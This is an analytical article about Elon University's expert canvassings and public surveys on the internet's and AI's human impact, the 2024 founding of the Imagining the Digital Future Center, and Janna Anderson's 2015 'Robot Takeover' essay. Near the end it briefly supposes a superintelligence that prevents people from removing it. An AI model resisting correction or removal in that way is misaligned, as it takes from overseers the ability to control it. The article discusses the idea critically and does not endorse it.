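The reviewers' main conclusion was that many forecasts were "on the mark," but they found that the majority was right or nearly right about only three of the nine scenarios. It was wrong about three, and partly right or impossible to judge on the rest. In two of the three successes, the majority had rejected a sweeping scenario, which is easier than endorsing one because a scenario with several parts fails if any part does.

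The reviewers' verdict on work and personal time is too generous. The scenario predicted that professionals would have "willingly eliminated" the boundary between the two and would be better off for it, but the reviewers based their verdict on the Covid-19 pandemic, which forced people to work at home. They were more careful about mobile access. About 93 percent of the world's population had at least 3G coverage, but only 53.6 percent used the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

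The reviewers chose only nine of the 33 scenarios for 2020 that the four canvassings had put to the experts. They grouped these into eight topics and did not explain their choice. Elon's timeline wrongly describes the review as covering all the predictions for 2020. The review's summary and detailed sections differ on when the researchers asked two of the questions; the table above follows the detailed sections. The 81 percent figure for human intelligence appears as 76 percent in Anderson and Rainie (2010), possibly because the two figures count different groups of respondents.

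Most of the nine people interviewed had been right, or at least more right than the majority. The engineer David Clark of MIT had expected local languages to flourish online. He explained in 2020 that it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. But with hundreds of answers to choose from, reviewers will always find some that look wise in hindsight. They were also generous in crediting Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, with anticipating the spread of mobile connections. He had also predicted that most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second everywhere by 2020, and typical speeds that year were far lower.

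The most useful interview was with the futurist Jamais Cascio. In 2009 he had argued against the writer Nicholas Carr's claim that the internet was weakening people's ability to concentrate, and the researchers based their question about intelligence on that debate. Looking back, Cascio thought he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he considered the main story, because he and other futurists had treated the mind as if it were only intelligence. The researchers' question also left out emotion. Respondents could choose only between an internet that made people smarter and one that did not.

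## The 2024 renaming and her present role

Rainie retired from Pew in 2023, and the partnership behind the canvassings ended that year. The last joint report came out in June and covered the best and worst changes in digital life that experts expected by 2035. That fall, Elon's center canvassed experts and polled the US public on AI's likely impact by 2040. The university launched the Imagining the Digital Future Center on February 29, 2024, with the results of both studies.

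Elon's accounts of the change differ by a year. The Imagining the Digital Future Center dates both the new name and Rainie's arrival to 2024. But his biography on the same website gives 2023 as the year he joined, and *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) also dates the renaming to 2023. Rainie probably started work that year, before the new name became public. Anderson and Rainie count 49 reports from the Pew years, while the center's history gives "more than 50." The lower figure fits the series numbering, because their April 2026 report was the 52nd in the series and the third since Pew left.

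Rainie became director and scholar-in-residence of the new center, which Elon funds and operates. Its official scope extends beyond the internet to the human effects of digital change in general, though every report since the launch has been about AI. Anderson and Rainie still canvass experts, but the center now also surveys the US public, often on the same subjects, so readers can compare the two groups' answers.

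### Anderson's position

Anderson had directed the old center from the start but did not become director of the new one. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, she is its co-founder and senior researcher. She co-writes the expert reports, helps lead the center's programs and manages the old center's archive. Besides the Early 1990s Predictions Database and the students' interviews, the archive includes Voices of the People, several hundred predictions that members of the public sent in between 2004 and 2013.

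Her status on the faculty is less certain. Elon University's directory still listed her as Professor of Journalism in June 2026. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026), the news release for the April report, gives her title as professor of communications. The two titles are compatible, since Elon teaches journalism in its School of Communications, but Pew describes her as a former professor on its page about her.

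Elon should be a more reliable source than Pew on whether it employs Anderson, but its directory entry for her is partly out of date. One paragraph still describes her as director of the Imagining the Internet Center, and the entry lists no building for her office. She may have stopped teaching but kept her title. Professor is still the best-supported description, though there is some doubt about whether she remains an active member of the faculty.

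### The reports of 2024 and 2025

The launch report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, drew on more than 300 experts. The experts predicted that people would have to rethink what it means to be human and reinvent or replace major institutions. The Americans polled were most concerned about privacy, job opportunities, their relationships with other people and basic human rights. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, many people in both studies were uncertain and uneasy rather than hopeful or alarmed.

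In January 2025 Anderson and Rainie asked hundreds of experts how much people would change over the next ten years as they adapted to AI. Their 286-page report, *Being Human in 2035*, came out that April. Most expected the change in people's native capacities and behaviors to be at least "deep and meaningful," according to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025). Many feared that AI would weaken people's sense of purpose and change how they think, feel and treat one another. Some hoped it would improve curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

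The researchers also asked the experts about 12 human traits, including social and emotional intelligence, analytical thinking and agency. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025), the experts' expectations were more negative than positive for nine of them. When the center asked the public about 12 traits that summer, the answers were more negative than positive for all 12.

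The public survey had a much firmer statistical basis than the expert canvassing, in which, as in every canvassing, the experts represented only themselves. The polling company SSRS questioned 1,005 adults from its probability-based panel between July 17 and 20, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025). Counting traits also hides the size of the pessimists' lead, because a trait counts as negative whether they lead by one point or by fifty.

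The summaries of the public survey differ. The center says more than half of Americans expect a "significant negative impact" on key human capacities, while *Poll*, Elon University's announcement of the same results, says only that they expect "significant impacts." Someone who expected large effects, both good and bad, would fit Elon's wording but not the center's.

### A resilience infrastructure

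For the April 2026 report, Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 experts to answer questions between December 26, 2025, and February 12, 2026. Of these, 386 answered at least one question, 251 answered the open-ended question in writing, and more than 160 wrote detailed essays. The response rate was at most just under 10 percent, which was higher than in 2022, but the group was smaller.

The main results were:

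- **When AI's role will grow:** 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Another 13 percent thought this would take 20 to 30 years.
- **How far it will reach:** 56 percent expected that AI would by then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Another 24 percent expected it to affect nearly half.
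- **How people will cope:** 45 percent thought people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all. About half thought they would be somewhat to very resilient.
- **How people will feel about it:** 33 percent expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI, 31 percent expected the reverse, and 33 percent expected equal amounts of both.

The second result is the hardest to interpret because "influence" and "control" are so different. A navigation app influences the route a driver takes, but the driver still chooses the destination. Someone who expected only this kind of influence could have given the same answer as someone who expected machines to control people's lives.

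Anderson and Rainie had written their questions with individual resilience in mind. Rainie said in the news release that he was surprised by how firmly the experts insisted on starting with institutions. Most thought that personal grit and adapting after the damage is done would no longer be enough. Many also expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and never feel a need for resilience, so telling them to be more careful would do little good.

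This is the reasoning behind a "resilience infrastructure," the report's term for coordinated measures by governments, companies, schools and communities to help people keep their judgment and independence as AI spreads. The experts also wanted individuals to learn to cope with AI themselves, but they put the coordinated measures first.

Their proposals for governments included international treaties, legal "red lines" for AI, independent safety audits before a system's release, and a way for people to challenge algorithmic decisions about them. They also suggested standard watermarks to identify AI-generated material and taxes to discourage companies from replacing workers. They wanted developers to stop designing products to capture attention, to build in pauses that make users reflect, and to present AI's answers as probable instead of certain. Employers could prohibit AI in some areas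 of work.

Schools would teach "existential literacy," an understanding of how technologies shape a person's goals, values and identity. Communities would invest in meeting places, citizen assemblies, and data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. Some experts wanted support for people who prefer to live mostly offline. The advice to individuals was to stop and think while using AI, consult other people, and spend less time on screens.

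The list is more useful as a collection of ideas than as a program. A legislature could require safety audits, but it would be hard to say when a country had achieved existential literacy. Anderson and Rainie did not rank the proposals, and they attribute them to "a share" of the experts without giving numbers for each. The release attributes the general call for a resilience infrastructure to a "vast majority" of respondents but gives no percentage. Since 135 of the 386 respondents did not answer the open-ended question, the phrase probably refers to most of those who did.

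The experts disagreed widely in their essays. Srinivasan Ramani, a member of the Internet Hall of Fame, called AI "the surest way to a global catastrophe humanity has so far invented." Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, expected people to rise to the challenge and predicted that "this will be our finest moment." Salman Khatani, of a futures institute in Pakistan, thought people had perhaps five to ten years to establish new habits and norms before AI's role became too entrenched to change.

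Some predictions were more specific. Gary Bolles, a writer on the future of work, expected AI agents to turn the internet into a network of databases with little need for websites. Nigel Cameron, a former president of a technology policy center, thought institutions would keep employment figures high by repeatedly lowering the retirement age. The forecaster Paul Saffo thought AI would eliminate solitude, because people would find it too tempting never to be alone. Roger Spitz, who founded a futures institute in San Francisco, feared superintelligence less than "superstupidity," in which people depend on systems they do not understand.

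Anderson and Rainie used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help find broad themes in the answers and organize the report, but not to write it. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about their own use of LLMs, 74 percent said they had used none, 19 percent had some help from one, and 7 percent said one had made a significant difference to their response. Using LLMs to sort hundreds of pages is reasonable, but they can miss unusual arguments or make a common one look universal. The full report includes the experts' complete essays, so readers can check the themes against them.

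### What the public expects

From May 14 to 18 that year, the center surveyed 1,505 US adults, including 1,163 LLM users, on the same subject. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported that 69 percent thought AI would weaken "human-to-human bonds," 33 percent a lot and 36 percent somewhat. They describe the survey as nationally representative.

The survey also asked respondents to choose between two statements about purpose. Sixty-four percent agreed that by replacing people in most tasks, AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life." The other 36 percent agreed that by freeing people from most routine tasks, it would let them find greater purpose. As in some of the canvassings, the choice combined two questions, in this case how much AI would take over and how that would affect people's sense of purpose. The pessimistic statement covered most tasks,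 but the hopeful one covered only most routine tasks. Neither suited respondents who expected AI to leave people's sense of purpose about the same.

People were gloomier about others than about themselves. Fifty-five percent of adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and only 15 percent were. Yet 42 percent of LLM users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, while 8 percent said it had made it worse. Users also reported more gains than losses in writing, creativity and motivation to learn. They may be right about these gains so far, since the worries are mostly about the future. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and about half of the users admitted to being lazy or taking shortcuts with AI at least some of the time.

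Rainie and Anderson concluded, fairly, that the public shared some of the experts' main concerns. But the experts wanted institutions to lead, and Americans doubted some of those institutions. Thirty-nine percent thought technology companies would be extremely or very effective in helping people adapt, and 34 percent thought the same of colleges and universities. Americans had much less confidence in the legal system and in state and federal governments, which would have to write and enforce many of the rules on the experts' list.

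In *Survey*, an article for Inside Higher Ed, Sanchez (2026) wrote that Americans were "increasingly concerned" about AI's effects on human connection and thinking. The survey's published comparisons with earlier results cover use and perceived intelligence, not concern about these effects. Sixty-five percent of adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025, and 56 percent of users thought the models were smarter than themselves, up from 49 percent. The earlier survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*, covered only 500 users and had a margin of error of 5.1 points, so the seven-point rise is only slightly larger than chance alone might produce.

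Anderson is not named on all of the public research. In May 2026, Rainie worked on another survey with Jason Husser, the director of the Elon University Poll. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) studied the 27 percent of adult internet users who used AI for emotional or social purposes. This group included people who confided in general chatbots, so it was much broader than users of companion apps. The polling company YouGov drew the respondents from online panels and matched them to census data. The accuracy of the results depends more on how well this matching worked than it did in the 2025 surveys, which used a randomly recruited panel.

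In October 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center published *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, a survey in which 83 percent of US adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. In the 2014 canvassing, 48 percent of experts had expected this, but the two groups are too different for the gap to show that people changed their minds. Among recent LLM users in the 2026 survey, the figure was similar, at 80 percent.

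The workers in that survey were again more hopeful about themselves. Half were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to their current jobs, and 40 percent that they would control their career paths. But 52 percent of all adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

### Anderson's own views on AI

Anderson has published far more of other people's opinions about AI than of her own. She stated her own view most clearly in the title of an essay she posted on Medium on August 12, 2015, "The Robot Takeover is Already Here." In the subtitle, she argued that the machines replacing people "do not have to have superintelligence" to carry out a takeover with overwhelming effects. Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond any human's in almost every field, and many warnings about AI start from the possibility that someone will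 build it.

Her argument is based on the difference between how capable a machine is and how much people depend on it. A simple program that screens every job application in a country has more power over applicants than a brilliant one that nobody uses. If this is right, it would be a mistake to wait for superintelligence before worrying about AI, because people can hand over their work and decisions one task at a time long before then. She similarly warned about blind reliance on software in her President's Report essay.

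The argument is sound and does not depend on any forecast of how intelligent machines will become, but "takeover" is too strong a word for what it describes. People can remove a bad screening program if they notice the harm and have the power to act, while the worry about superintelligence is that a machine might prevent them from doing so. Audits and a right of appeal could help with bad screening programs but might be useless against a superintelligence. If "already here" referred to jobs, it was premature in 2015, since US employment kept growing until the pandemic.

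She also saw some promise in technology that year. She published an article in the International Social Science Journal on the individualization of higher education, with a subtitle about how technology could "revolutionize opportunities for teaching and learning."

Her statement in the April 2026 news release sounds much like the Medium essay. She said the main risk "is not a single catastrophic AI event" but a gradual transfer of human agency, until people and institutions find it harder to question or even notice what has changed. This drift, she said, could look like progress in the short term while weakening judgment, accountability and shared truth. She was describing what "these experts" had written, but at least one of them, Ramani, had warned of a catastrophe.

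The report's executive summary makes it easy to confuse the experts' views with Anderson's. It often introduces a concern as the experts' and then continues for several sentences without attribution, as when it states that AI systems "strip individuals of the ability to independently evaluate options." Such passages summarize the respondents' views and are not evidence of Anderson's, though she may well agree with many of them. She also helped choose the questions and themes, and because she has worried about creeping dependence since at least 2015, she may be quick to recognize it in other people's essays.
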